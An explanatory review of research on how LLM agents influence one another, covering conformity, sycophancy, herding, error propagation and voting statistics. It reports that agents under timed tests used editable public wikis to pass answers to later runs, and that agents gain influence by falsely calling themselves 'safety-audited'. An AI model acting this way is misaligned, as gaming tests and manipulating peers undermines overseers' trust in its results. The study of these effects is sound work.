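# How groups of LLM agents influence one another, and whether their critique makes science more reliable

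## What is a group of LLM agents, and why does independent judgement matter?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM working on a task, often with tools (such as a web browser or a way to run code) and some form of memory, so that its outputs count as actions or messages. Several agents running together form a multi-agent system when at least some of them see what others have said or chosen. Companies and researchers use these systems to search the web, write software, prove theorems and criticise scientific papers, partly in the hope that several agents will catch mistakes that one would miss. Whether they do depends a good deal on how independently the agents reach their answers.

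### Agents and the links between them

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent by a loop in which a model plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Experimenters often use the word more loosely, for a model that is given a persona and a question, answers once or twice, and stops. Reid's definition would exclude some of these, but the difference probably matters little for studying influence, as long as the answer can depend on what other agents have said or done.

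Ten copies of one model with identical instructions count as ten agents because each runs with its own context, the text it works from. Their opinions may not be independent, though, because they share the same model and instructions.

Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. A link can run in only one direction. For example, *ACIArena* (2026), a framework for evaluating attacks that spread from agent to agent, represents a system as a set of arrows, each meaning that one agent sends messages to another. Groups vary widely in size. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a Claude model coordinated about sixty subagents (agents that another agent starts) in Anthropic's August 2026 work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The following month, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had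 worked for 88 hours on a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth external force. In mid-2026, the ordinary businesses that Reid's team consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, though agents working for different members of staff could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

### Four channels of influence

The most obvious link between agents is a direct message. One agent reads another's answer before writing its own, or takes over a half-finished task. A lot of information can be lost between them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

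Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages, through displayed counts or rankings. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs from a catalogue of 48, newly generated so that the models were unlikely to know them. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and recommended as many of the four as it liked. Some agents saw nothing of the others' choices. A second group saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents, and a third also saw the titles sorted by that count. In all 13 models, the counts alone shifted recommendations away from those that agents made independently.

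Text that an agent writes in a shared document stays there after the agent stops running. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions discovered that some small public wikis accepted their edits, and used the pages to pass questions and answers to later runs. Each agent ran for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what was visible each time an agent using one of 1,201 usernames made a choice. The agents took up an option roughly in proportion to its share of what they could see. A page that filled a fifth of the recent-edits list drew about a fifth of the choices, and if two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones. Among equally visible pages, it made little difference whether a few agents or fifty had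 already written there. The logs record what was available to read but not what the agents read, so the study can only match their behaviour to what they could have seen.

Finally, one agent may merge the work of the rest. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits up a question, starts subagents that search in parallel, and compiles their findings into one answer. The subagents cannot coordinate with each other, which keeps their searches separate, but the lead agent shapes all of them through its instructions. When it told them only to research "the semiconductor shortage", two subagents did the same work on current supply chains while another studied the car-chip crisis of 2021. The lead agent also decides the final answer without a vote, so if four subagents report the right figure and it prefers a wrong one from the fifth, the system gives the wrong answer.

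### Conformity, sycophancy, herding and error propagation

Suppose five agents check an invoice for 17 items at $24 each. The correct subtotal is $408, and a plausible wrong answer is $418. Current models can do this calculation easily, but it stands in for a harder one. The group can end up with $418 in several ways.

*Conformity* is when an agent changes its answer to match those of its peers, the other agents whose answers it sees before giving its own. For example, an agent in a group of five works out $408, sees that the other four have written $418, and switches to $418.

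*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy, and it can happen without a majority. For example, the fifth agent might work out $408, then agree to $418 when the person who asked says that must surely be the answer. Reid and colleagues trace both sycophancy and conformity to developers training models to be agreeable to users, which in a group leads the models to defer to other agents.

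*Herding* means many agents following earlier agents' choices instead of their own judgement. Let the five answer one at a time beneath a running tally. The first two slip and enter $418. The third sees two votes for $418 and adds its own, the fourth sees three, the fifth sees four. Hashemi and colleagues point out what sets this apart from the usual tests of conformity and sycophancy, in which the experimenter supplies the majority answer or the user's opinion from outside. In their song experiment the group produces the signal itself, and each agent that follows makes it stronger for the next. (In an information cascade, the extreme case, each agent follows its predecessors whatever its own evidence says.)

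*Error propagation* happens when agents take another agent's mistake as input. Say the first agent works out the subtotal, the second adds 10% tax, and the other three check the date, the address and the account number. The first wrongly writes $418. The second adds the tax correctly but gets $459.80 instead of the true total, $448.80, and the other three find no errors in their own parts. The later agents didn't give in to the first, because they were never asked for their own view of the subtotal and so had none to abandon.

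Following others can still be sensible. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time and the only possible answers are $418 and $408. If four agents independently reached $418 and a fifth reached $408, the odds are about 13 to 1 that $418 is right, and the fifth should switch unless it can recheck the sum. If three of the four copied the first, there is only one independent opinion on each side and the odds are even. The tally is the same in both cases, so the fifth agent cannot use it to tell them apart. Even when switching is sensible for the agent, its vote then gives the group no new information.

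### What a majority vote is worth

The case for asking several agents rests on a result in probability that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. He considered voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. If their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

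Take five agents, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which agents are right. The three probabilities add up to 0.837, so the vote is right about 83.7% of the time and avoids nearly half of the errors a single agent would make. With nine such agents, the vote would be right about 90% of the time.

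If five agents that are each right 70% of the time always err together, their majority is also right 70% of the time. If they vote identically on a randomly chosen half of the questions and independently on the other half, the majority is right about 76.8% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most of the voters. For example, when five independent agents are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time.

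Dependence affects the reliability of a unanimous verdict even more. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, all five are right together 16.8% of the time and all five are wrong together about 0.24% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is right in nearly 99 cases out of 100. If the agents always err together, every verdict is unanimous and three in ten are wrong. Someone who saw only the five matching answers could not tell which kind of group produced them.

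The same concern predates language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasting, cites experiments with human crowds, including work by Lorenz and colleagues in 2011, as evidence that just seeing other people's predictions can narrow the range of opinion and make the pooled estimate less accurate.

### The effective number of votes

Most real groups lie somewhere between full independence and perfect unison. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, places them on that scale with a formula from survey sampling, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

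effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. Each voter gets a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right, and r is the correlation between two voters' scores, averaged over all pairs. An r of 0 means that errors are uncorrelated on average, and an r of 1 means that the voters always err on the same questions.

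The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent records cuts the variance to 1/n of a single record's. Correlation between the records multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance. For five agents with r = 0.5, it is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Average correlation r | 5 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling (1/r) |
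|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is discouraging because the effective number of voters never exceeds 1/r, however many are added at a given r. At r = 0.5 the limit is two, so a hundred agents are worth barely more than nine agents. Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was worth about two votes.

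The formula treats voters as interchangeable, with equal weight, similar error rates and roughly the same correlation between every pair. If four of five agents are exact copies and the fifth is independent, six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0. The average, r, is then 0.6 and the formula gives about 1.5 votes, even though someone who knew which agents were copies could recover two separate opinions. Kohli checked the panel with a second estimate that does not need equal correlations and got almost the same number. Computing r also requires an answer key. It measures only whether two agents were both wrong, which matters less if they gave different wrong answers, because those votes are split. The result also doesn't convert directly into accuracy, since different patterns of error can have the same r but produce different majorities.

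Another limit of the formula is that it averages over all questions, so it can miss an improvement confined to close votes. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges mark computer code as correct or incorrect, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the code's tests. The effective number of votes did not measurably change, but accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the roughly 16% of items where the judges had split 4–3. Accuracy could not change on the other items, because replacing one vote cannot overturn a majority of 5–2 or larger. The formula is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular extra check is worth having, though it is a reasonable guide to how much a panel's votes overlap in general.

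### Copied errors and shared errors

Agents can lose their independence by copying one another, or they can lack it from the start because they share training data, a base model or a prompt, and so have the same faults. Reid and colleagues say both can lead to "false consensus", in which a group agrees on a wrong conclusion and the agreement makes it look well supported. The correlation r can be the same in both cases.

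A copied error can in principle be traced to its source. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, imagines an agent preparing a brief for an event. One service asserts without support that the resources are available, other services summarise the assertion, and several publishers then appear to the agent to agree. Boots counts this as a single "evidentiary root", however many publishers repeat it. Correcting the original may leave the summaries uncorrected. In Boots's experiments with a small model, 8.1% of later decisions were invalid when the correction also named the reports built on the bad source, compared with 14.4% when it did not.

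Agents can share a fault without exchanging any messages, so shared faults leave no such trail. All five could work on the invoice separately and still write $418. Reid's team cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Kohli describes that figure more narrowly, as holding on some benchmarks. By comparison, two wrong answers picked at random on a four-choice question would match a third of the time. Gradient Institute, where Reid works, warns about agents that are "the same agent wearing different labels" vouching for one another.

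To tell the two apart, one can ask the agents separately first. Errors they share before any contact cannot come from copying within the group, and whatever contact adds is influence. The song experiment works this way, with the agents that saw no counts as the baseline. In a rougher version of this test on the wiki, De Marzo and colleagues looked at which of two competing forms an agent used when its page showed only one. Agents that saw only "#4" for the fourth round of a task still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, while agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. They interpret these uses of the missing form as the model's own habit. Such uses are less common for labels coined on the wiki, which an agent could hardly produce without having seen them, than for capitals and number formats, which every copy of the model already uses.

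Copying and shared faults also make each other worse. An agent is less likely to catch a wrong figure it receives if it would have made the same mistake itself, so mistakes spread further through a team built on one model. The two problems need different remedies. Hiding the agents' answers from one another until all have voted prevents copying but does not fix shared faults. Replacing some of the agents with different models may reduce shared faults, but the new agents can still copy the others' answers if they can read them before giving their own.

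## When does an agent give up a correct answer to agree with others?

In experiments published from 1951 onwards, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others had the same length. The answer was obvious, but each participant sat among several of Asch's confederates, who on some trials all named the same wrong line before the participant spoke. Participants also gave the wrong answer on about 32% of those trials. When one confederate named the correct line, the figure fell to about 5.5%. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) use both numbers as a human benchmark for language models.

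In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. In informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence about the truth, while in normative influence they go along to avoid standing out, whatever they believe. The lines in Asch's experiments were so easy to judge that participants had little need for others' answers as evidence. A language model has no reputation to lose, and it is harder to tell which questions are easy for it.

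### Asch's experiment with a model in the chair

Soffer's team use the usual method. A model first answers multiple-choice questions alone, and the researchers keep only the ones it gets right. They then put each one in a fresh prompt, together with the answers of seven invented participants. In one example, the question is how to classify a student's proposal that a plant will gain mass in proportion to the light it receives. The right answer is "as a hypothesis", but the prompt shows Participants 1 to 7 all choosing "as a theory" before the model gives its own answer. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the participants' wrong answer, not counting switches to any other option.

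The peers are scripted because live agents would vary from trial to trial, making it hard to tell what caused an agent to switch answers. Soffer and colleagues argue that little is lost, since a live agent's answer would also reach the model as text, indistinguishable from a scripted one. That seems right for a single exchange of bare answers, but it doesn't cover discussions in which peers can explain their answers, reply, or revise their answers.

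Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built the best-known early benchmark of this kind, BenchForm. It has 3,299 questions from a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, six scripted peers, and five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: the peers all give the right answer before the model's turn.
- Wrong Guidance: the peers all give the same wrong answer.
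- Trust: the peers answer correctly in earlier rounds, then give a wrong answer in the last one.
- Doubt: the peers answer wrongly in earlier rounds, then give the right answer in the last one.

When peers gave wrong answers (the Wrong Guidance condition), GPT-4o gave up 24.4% of the answers it had got right alone, and Llama 3.1 405B gave up 10.0%. Peers were more persuasive when they had first built a record of good answers (the Trust condition), and the shares rose to 37.9% and 15.3%. Llama 3 70B gave up 33.9% of its correct answers after one round of trust-building and 44.4% after five.

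The largest losses came under Doubt, at an average of 47.2% across the five main models, compared with 23.5% under Wrong Guidance. Weng and colleagues count the Doubt losses as conformity, but the peers are right in the last round, so a model that gets the question wrong is disagreeing with them. It may have learned to distrust the peers, or a long history of wrong answers may make it answer worse. Either way, the Doubt figures are a poor measure of how often models give in to their peers.

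Bigger models held out better. Qwen2 7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance, which makes it close to an echo, while the 72B version of the same model lost 28.9%. (The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.)

### Hard questions and plausible mistakes

The most consistent finding is that models give up correct answers more often on questions they find hard. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested this on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The less accurate Llama 3 8B was in a subject, the more often it adopted a wrong answer from invented peers, even though the test used only questions it had answered correctly. The correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.78. The four models in the study also conformed more on questions where they had given their original answer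 a lower probability. In a control, the peers gave a random mixture of wrong answers. Adding more of these peers barely lowered the model's accuracy, so the conformity came from the peers' agreement rather than from the number of answers in the prompt.

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) used images, so they could set the difficulty directly. Models judged which of two lines, colours or groups of dots matched a reference, after reading the answers of up to ten peers. As the researchers made two colours more alike, conformity in their main model, Qwen2.5 32B, rose almost steadily (a rank correlation of 0.97). The model's confidence predicted conformity much less well, and in some models conformity rose with confidence. Zhu's team had found more conformity when models were less confident, but they compared answers across questions of all kinds,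 while Bellina and colleagues tested whether confidence mattered at a given level of difficulty. Much of the link in Zhu's result could come from hard questions both lowering confidence and raising conformity.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence a hundred times. For "the ___ destruction of the rainforest", GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". Each model then chose between two candidate words (plus two fillers), first with no peers and then after up to ten invented participants had all picked the word it preferred less.

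When that word was another of the model's regular answers, one participant raised its share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Ten participants raised the share by 30 points when the model had never written the word but it left the sentence's meaning largely intact, and not at all when the word changed the meaning. The shift between regular answers ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

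So the strongest models still follow their peers, but only towards answers they find plausible. None of these words is plainly wrong, as $418 is for 17 items at $24 each, so the experiment doesn't show how often such models abandon a correct answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) offers the nearest evidence, though the pushback comes from a user. It compares how often models drop an answer when they are certain of it and when they are not. For GPT-5.4, uncertainty raised the rate by about 16 points on business and economics questions. For the older Llama 3.3 70B, the increase on economics was 70 points. I think progress has made more questions easy for models, but has done less to change how they behave on the questions they still find hard.

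### How many peers, and whose

In Asch's kind of experiment, people are nearly as likely to give in to three or four confederates as to a larger group. Bellina and colleagues found that most of their models conformed more and more as the group grew to ten, and some ended up giving the wrong answer almost every time. In a few of the larger models, conformity levelled off at three or four peers, as it does in people. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's six models, it levelled off at about five. An attacker who wants to sway a recent model therefore gains little by inventing more peers than that, and would do better to choose a more believable wrong answer.

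Who the peers are also matters. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks ranging from a text version of Asch's lines to science questions and logic puzzles. With seven unlabelled peers who all gave the same wrong answer, the models conformed 13.3% of the time, well below Asch's 32%. One weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, and without it the average would be about 11%.

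The researchers then added a sentence assigning the model to a group and labeled each peer's answer with that peer's group. They tried three divisions: Group Blue versus Group Green, AI assistants versus humans, and the model's own family versus GPT models. Peers from the model's own group (the in-group) raised conformity to 16.7%, and peers from the other group (the out-group) lowered it to 7.6%. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 study by the psychologist Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with another.

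Conformity fell the most, to 4.2%, when only a meaningless colour marked the out-group. When the out-group was human, conformity was 11.8%, which the researchers could not distinguish from the rate with unlabelled peers. They suggest this may be because developers train models to take human input seriously, or because the models already assume unlabelled participants are human.

Asch's other result did not carry over. When one of the seven unlabelled peers gave the correct answer, the models conformed 14.1% of the time, about the same as before. With group labels, this correct peer, or ally, could make things worse:

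| Majority giving the wrong answer | Correct ally | Answer only | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | none | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Unlabelled | unlabelled | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| In-group | none | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| In-group | in-group | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| In-group | out-group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Out-group | none | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Out-group | in-group | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Out-group | out-group | 8.3% | 5.3% |

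The 21.4% figure is the worrying one because it shows that a model in Group Blue, facing six Blue peers who are wrong and one Green peer who is right, follows the Blue majority more often than if Green had said nothing useful. Perhaps a lone outsider makes the division between the groups more noticeable. A team that mixes models from different companies could have the same problem when the only agent that spots a mistake is labeled as another company's model.

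Labels that claim merit had larger effects than colour labels. When the wrong majority and the model shared a safety credential, such as "safety-audited agent", conformity reached 23.5%, and it rose to 35.8% when a correct ally lacked the credential. Nothing in the prompt supported the claim, so an agent could gain influence just by describing itself as audited.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved conformity with unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. The out-group ally no longer did any clear harm. The study's results may not extend to the strongest models of late 2026, which usually reason before they answer and are newer and stronger than all 12 models tested. Still, companies often turn reasoning off to save money, particularly for small models that do routine work inside larger systems.

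In Bellina and colleagues' colour task, Qwen2.5 32B conformed markedly less when only 20% of its peers were allies, meaning they gave the right answer, and its conformity almost disappeared when half were. In Soffer's study, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters also conformed less with one unlabelled ally, though only by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while five of the eight smaller models conformed more. Model size may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

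### When following is the right choice

These experiments make conformity look more foolish than it is, because they include only questions the model first answered correctly and the model isn't told that its first answer was right.

The invoice calculation also applies to Soffer's set-up if there are two possible answers, and the model and its seven peers are each independently right 70% of the time. If all seven peers disagree with the model, the odds are about 160 to 1 that the peers are right. If one peer agrees with the model, the odds are still about 30 to 1 that the other six are right. A model that only maximized accuracy would switch in both cases. It would have no reason to switch if three peers agreed with it, because the count would be four against four.

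The two smallest models in Soffer's study behaved a little like this. Their conformity was 27.8% with no allies, 29.2% with one, 25.2% with two, 15.2% with three and 3.5% with four. So ignoring a single ally can be reasonable, given how many agents are on each side. The jump to 21.4% when the ally comes from the out-group is much harder to defend. An outsider's dissent could be evidence for the majority's answer only if outsiders were right less often than chance, and a colour gives no reason to think they are.

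These odds hold only for independent peers. By Kish's formula, seven peers whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 count as 1.75 independent votes.

Models follow others more when they are less likely to be right themselves, which passes one rough test of rational deference. Following others with a good track record, as in BenchForm's Trust protocol, is also sensible. Other results fit normative influence better. Bellina's team found that most of the models they tested conformed more when told that their answers would be public, which should make no difference to an agent that conforms only to improve its accuracy. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, report signs of normative conformity in up to five of six models, and suggest that it has a different internal basis from informational conformity.

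Whether following others helps overall depends on how often it corrects mistakes. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave 2,500 questions to four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with six scripted peers, and kept the answers that other studies discard. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models changed 15.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 32.7% of their mistakes. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, and when all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their mistakes. Because agreement among peers increased the harm by 47 percentage points and the help by only 19, Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

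This comparison probably overstates the gap. In the split group, the right answer already has three votes and no other answer has more than one, so the baseline pushes models towards the truth, keeping harm low and help high before the peers become unanimous. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, differ by 11 points. This gap appears in three of the four models, while Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time whether they were right or wrong. Some of the gap may come from the questions, as Qu's team acknowledge, because those that a model got wrong are likely to be harder. The peers also gave only an answer letter and no reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not enough to show it why a wrong answer is wrong.

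The final rates allow a rough estimate of how accurate a unanimous group must be for an agent to gain from seeing its answer. If the agent is right 70% of the time and the group is right with probability q, regardless of whether the agent is right, the agent gains 0.3 × 0.515 × q from corrections and loses 0.7 × 0.629 × (1 − q) from being misled. The two are equal when q is about 0.74. An agent that always adopted the group's answer would break even at 0.70, so the difference between the two rates raises the required group accuracy by only about four points. The bigger danger is that the group may be wrong on the same questions as the agent, because it can then correct few of the agent's errors.

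Unanimous peers can also lead an agent to switch from one wrong answer to another. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had started with a wrong answer switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time, compared with 20.7% when the peers were split. This doesn't change the agent's accuracy, but it can change the group's, because the wrong votes are no longer split between different answers.

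Qu and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. This cut the harm caused by unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also accepted fewer good corrections. Soffer's team tested only wrong majorities, so some of the drop to 6.7% in their results could reflect greater stubbornness rather than better judgement.

### Do models recognise the experiment?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations with LLM agents, raises a more basic objection, that these tests don't measure social behaviour at all. One of its examples is *Herd Behavior* (2025), by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar. They showed a model one peer's answer, chosen from the model's own ranking of the options. The model switched 48% of the time on average when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option the model had thought least likely. In another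 experiment, they presented several peers as a count, a percentage, a list of names, separate statements, or statements with reasons. The model switched most often when the statements included reasons.

*The PIMMUR Principles* criticises this set-up on two grounds. Only one model is ever active, and it responds to fixed text, so there is no interaction. The set-up also resembles a textbook experiment so closely that the model may recognise it and behave as expected. When the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from the simulations and asked what the researchers were studying, the models answered correctly 65.2% of the time. Conformity studies did especially badly. Of those the auditors could assess, only 15.6% kept their purpose hidden from most of the models.

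The auditors then re-ran Cho's test as a round-table discussion, in which the model had to work out the others' opinions from what they wrote. Switching fell, and in some configurations the effect vanished. Overall, the odds of a switch were 1.54 times as high in the original format, so a switching rate of 48% there would correspond to about 37% in the discussion. This reduction is substantial but leaves most of the effect in place. Because the new version changed several things at once, we can't tell whether recognition, the lack of interaction or the tidy display of votes was responsible.

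In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran Asch's conformity experiment on models with and without naming it in the prompt. When the prompt described a routine group task, two Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B almost never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, the Llama models hardly changed, but gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time. In some of its replies, it stated the correct length and then said it would follow the group anyway.

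This shows that a model can put on conformity as a performance, at least when the prompt all but asks for one. It doesn't show that models do so whenever they recognise an experiment. The unnamed version was still the textbook task, about as recognisable as a psychology experiment can be, and it produced no conformity. (Bose did not check whether the models had in fact recognised it.)

Role-playing also fits the other results badly. Asch's participants are famous for endorsing plainly wrong answers, so a model imitating them should do the same. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's models almost never moved towards far-fetched words, though they moved a great deal towards other words in otherwise similar prompts. Larger models should also be better at recognising a famous experiment, and so should conform more if they were role-playing. In Soffer's study, however, the four largest models conformed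 7.1% of the time with unlabelled peers, and the two smallest 27.8%. These patterns are explained more simply by how difficult the question is for the model and how plausible the wrong answer is.

The complaint about fixed text is stronger against studies that draw conclusions about human society, which are the main target of *The PIMMUR Principles*. Software that connects agents does paste one agent's answer, or a tally of votes, into another's prompt. The counts in Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, for example, came from other agents. It is therefore useful for an engineer to know how a model responds to a line of text reporting five votes for $418, whether or not people would respond the same way.

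Studies with live agents also find conformity, though they measure it less cleanly. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues ran more than 2,500 debates on contentious topics, which have no right answer to abandon, and found that agents that began neutral took on the positions of those around them. In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested live agents on school-level arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. Among agents that saw no peers' answers at first and two in the next round, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right by more than 15%. This imbalance alone does not prove that a typical agent is easier to mislead than to correct, because most agents probably start out right on problems this easy and so have more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix.

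## Does an agent that gives in change its mind?

Social psychologists distinguish *public compliance*, in which people say what the group says but keep their own opinion, from *private acceptance*, in which they come to hold the group's opinion. *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a study of discussions between LLM agents, summarises the research on people as showing that majorities like those in Asch's experiments mostly produce compliance, while minorities change private judgements more than public behaviour.

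The difference matters to anyone who counts agents' votes, because a public vote looks the same whether agents comply or change their minds. Suppose three of the five agents checking the invoice first work out $408, the other two write $418, and after a discussion all five say $418. A secret ballot would then give $408 by three votes to two if the three only complied, but $418 by five votes to none if they accepted the wrong answer.

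Researchers look for an LLM's private view by asking it again where the other agents can't see the reply, or by examining the numbers inside the model as it answers. Both methods need the peers' messages to stay in the prompt. Without them, the model would answer as if the discussion hadn't happened, because a discussion doesn't change the model itself, only its prompt.

### Where sycophancy comes from

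The usual explanation for agreeable models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a preference model to predict those choices. They then train the LLM to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, this training rewards agreement.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, compared truthful answers that corrected a user's misconception with persuasive answers that endorsed it. Both people and the preference model for Claude 2 sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer. The test was hard because the researchers sampled 4,096 responses and used a preference model to pick the most convincing. The incentive for sycophancy was still present in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes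 Dependence* (2025), which found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy made participants trust the models more.

It is less clear whether this habit explains deference to other agents. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, compared models from four families with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. Each model read three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. The base version gave in at least as often as the trained one in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, base Qwen gave in 92.0% of the time and the trained version 37.9%. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that training partly corrects the weakness instead of causing it. However, a base model continues a document, and after three arguments for an answer, that answer is a likely continuation, so the two versions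 may give in for different reasons.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether models give in even when no peers are present. Six small models answered a question, read six lines asserting a wrong answer, and answered again. When the lines said only "The answer is B", the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers just asked them to double-check. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. The figure was still 67.7% when the lines appeared inside a corrupted log file, which makes it less likely that the models were mistaking unsigned lines for the user's opinion. At least in small models, much of what looks like deference to peers is therefore a response to repeated text.

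The speaker still makes some difference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that seven models agreed with a wrong answer more often when the prompt used "I believe" than when it used "they believe", by 13.6% on average. That fits a habit of pleasing users. Kumarappan and Mujoo's main model gave in to an insistent user on 44% of questions and to three named peers on 75.75%, but the peer prompt ended with a line announcing that all three agreed. Without that line and the peers' names, the model gave in on 35.75% of questions, less often than to the user.

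Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy between live agents. GPT-5-mini read the debate transcripts and scored how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning of its own. Agents with higher scores also abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). This is weak evidence that sycophancy makes agents abandon correct answers, because the scoring instructions count an unreasoned switch to another agent's answer as sycophancy. A single switch away from a correct answer can therefore raise both measures.

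Yao's team also told agents how agreeable to be, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst. The best pairs often mixed the two roles, though two troublemakers did best when Qwen debated Llama on commonsense questions. Across all 81 combinations for that pair, accuracy ranged only from 79.0% to 82.1%, so the instruction made little difference.

### Asking agents in private

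An agent that agrees only to please others should answer differently when nobody can see its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes this argument about users, and Bito and colleagues had already applied it to peers. They told each model that it preferred, for example, an apple to a banana as a room decoration, and that its peers preferred the banana. Four of the six models sided with their peers more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. The models' "private preference" was a single line in the prompt, given without reasons, so the results show that the models respond to an audience, but not that they suppress a view of their own.

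*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looks for *pluralistic ignorance* among agents, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each believes that few others object. In each of 100 scenarios, such as a company ordering staff back to the office, the prompts gave 16 agents reasons to oppose a policy and 4 agents reasons to support it. YS first asked each agent privately what it truly thought, then ran two rounds of group discussion. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not oppose the policy in public.

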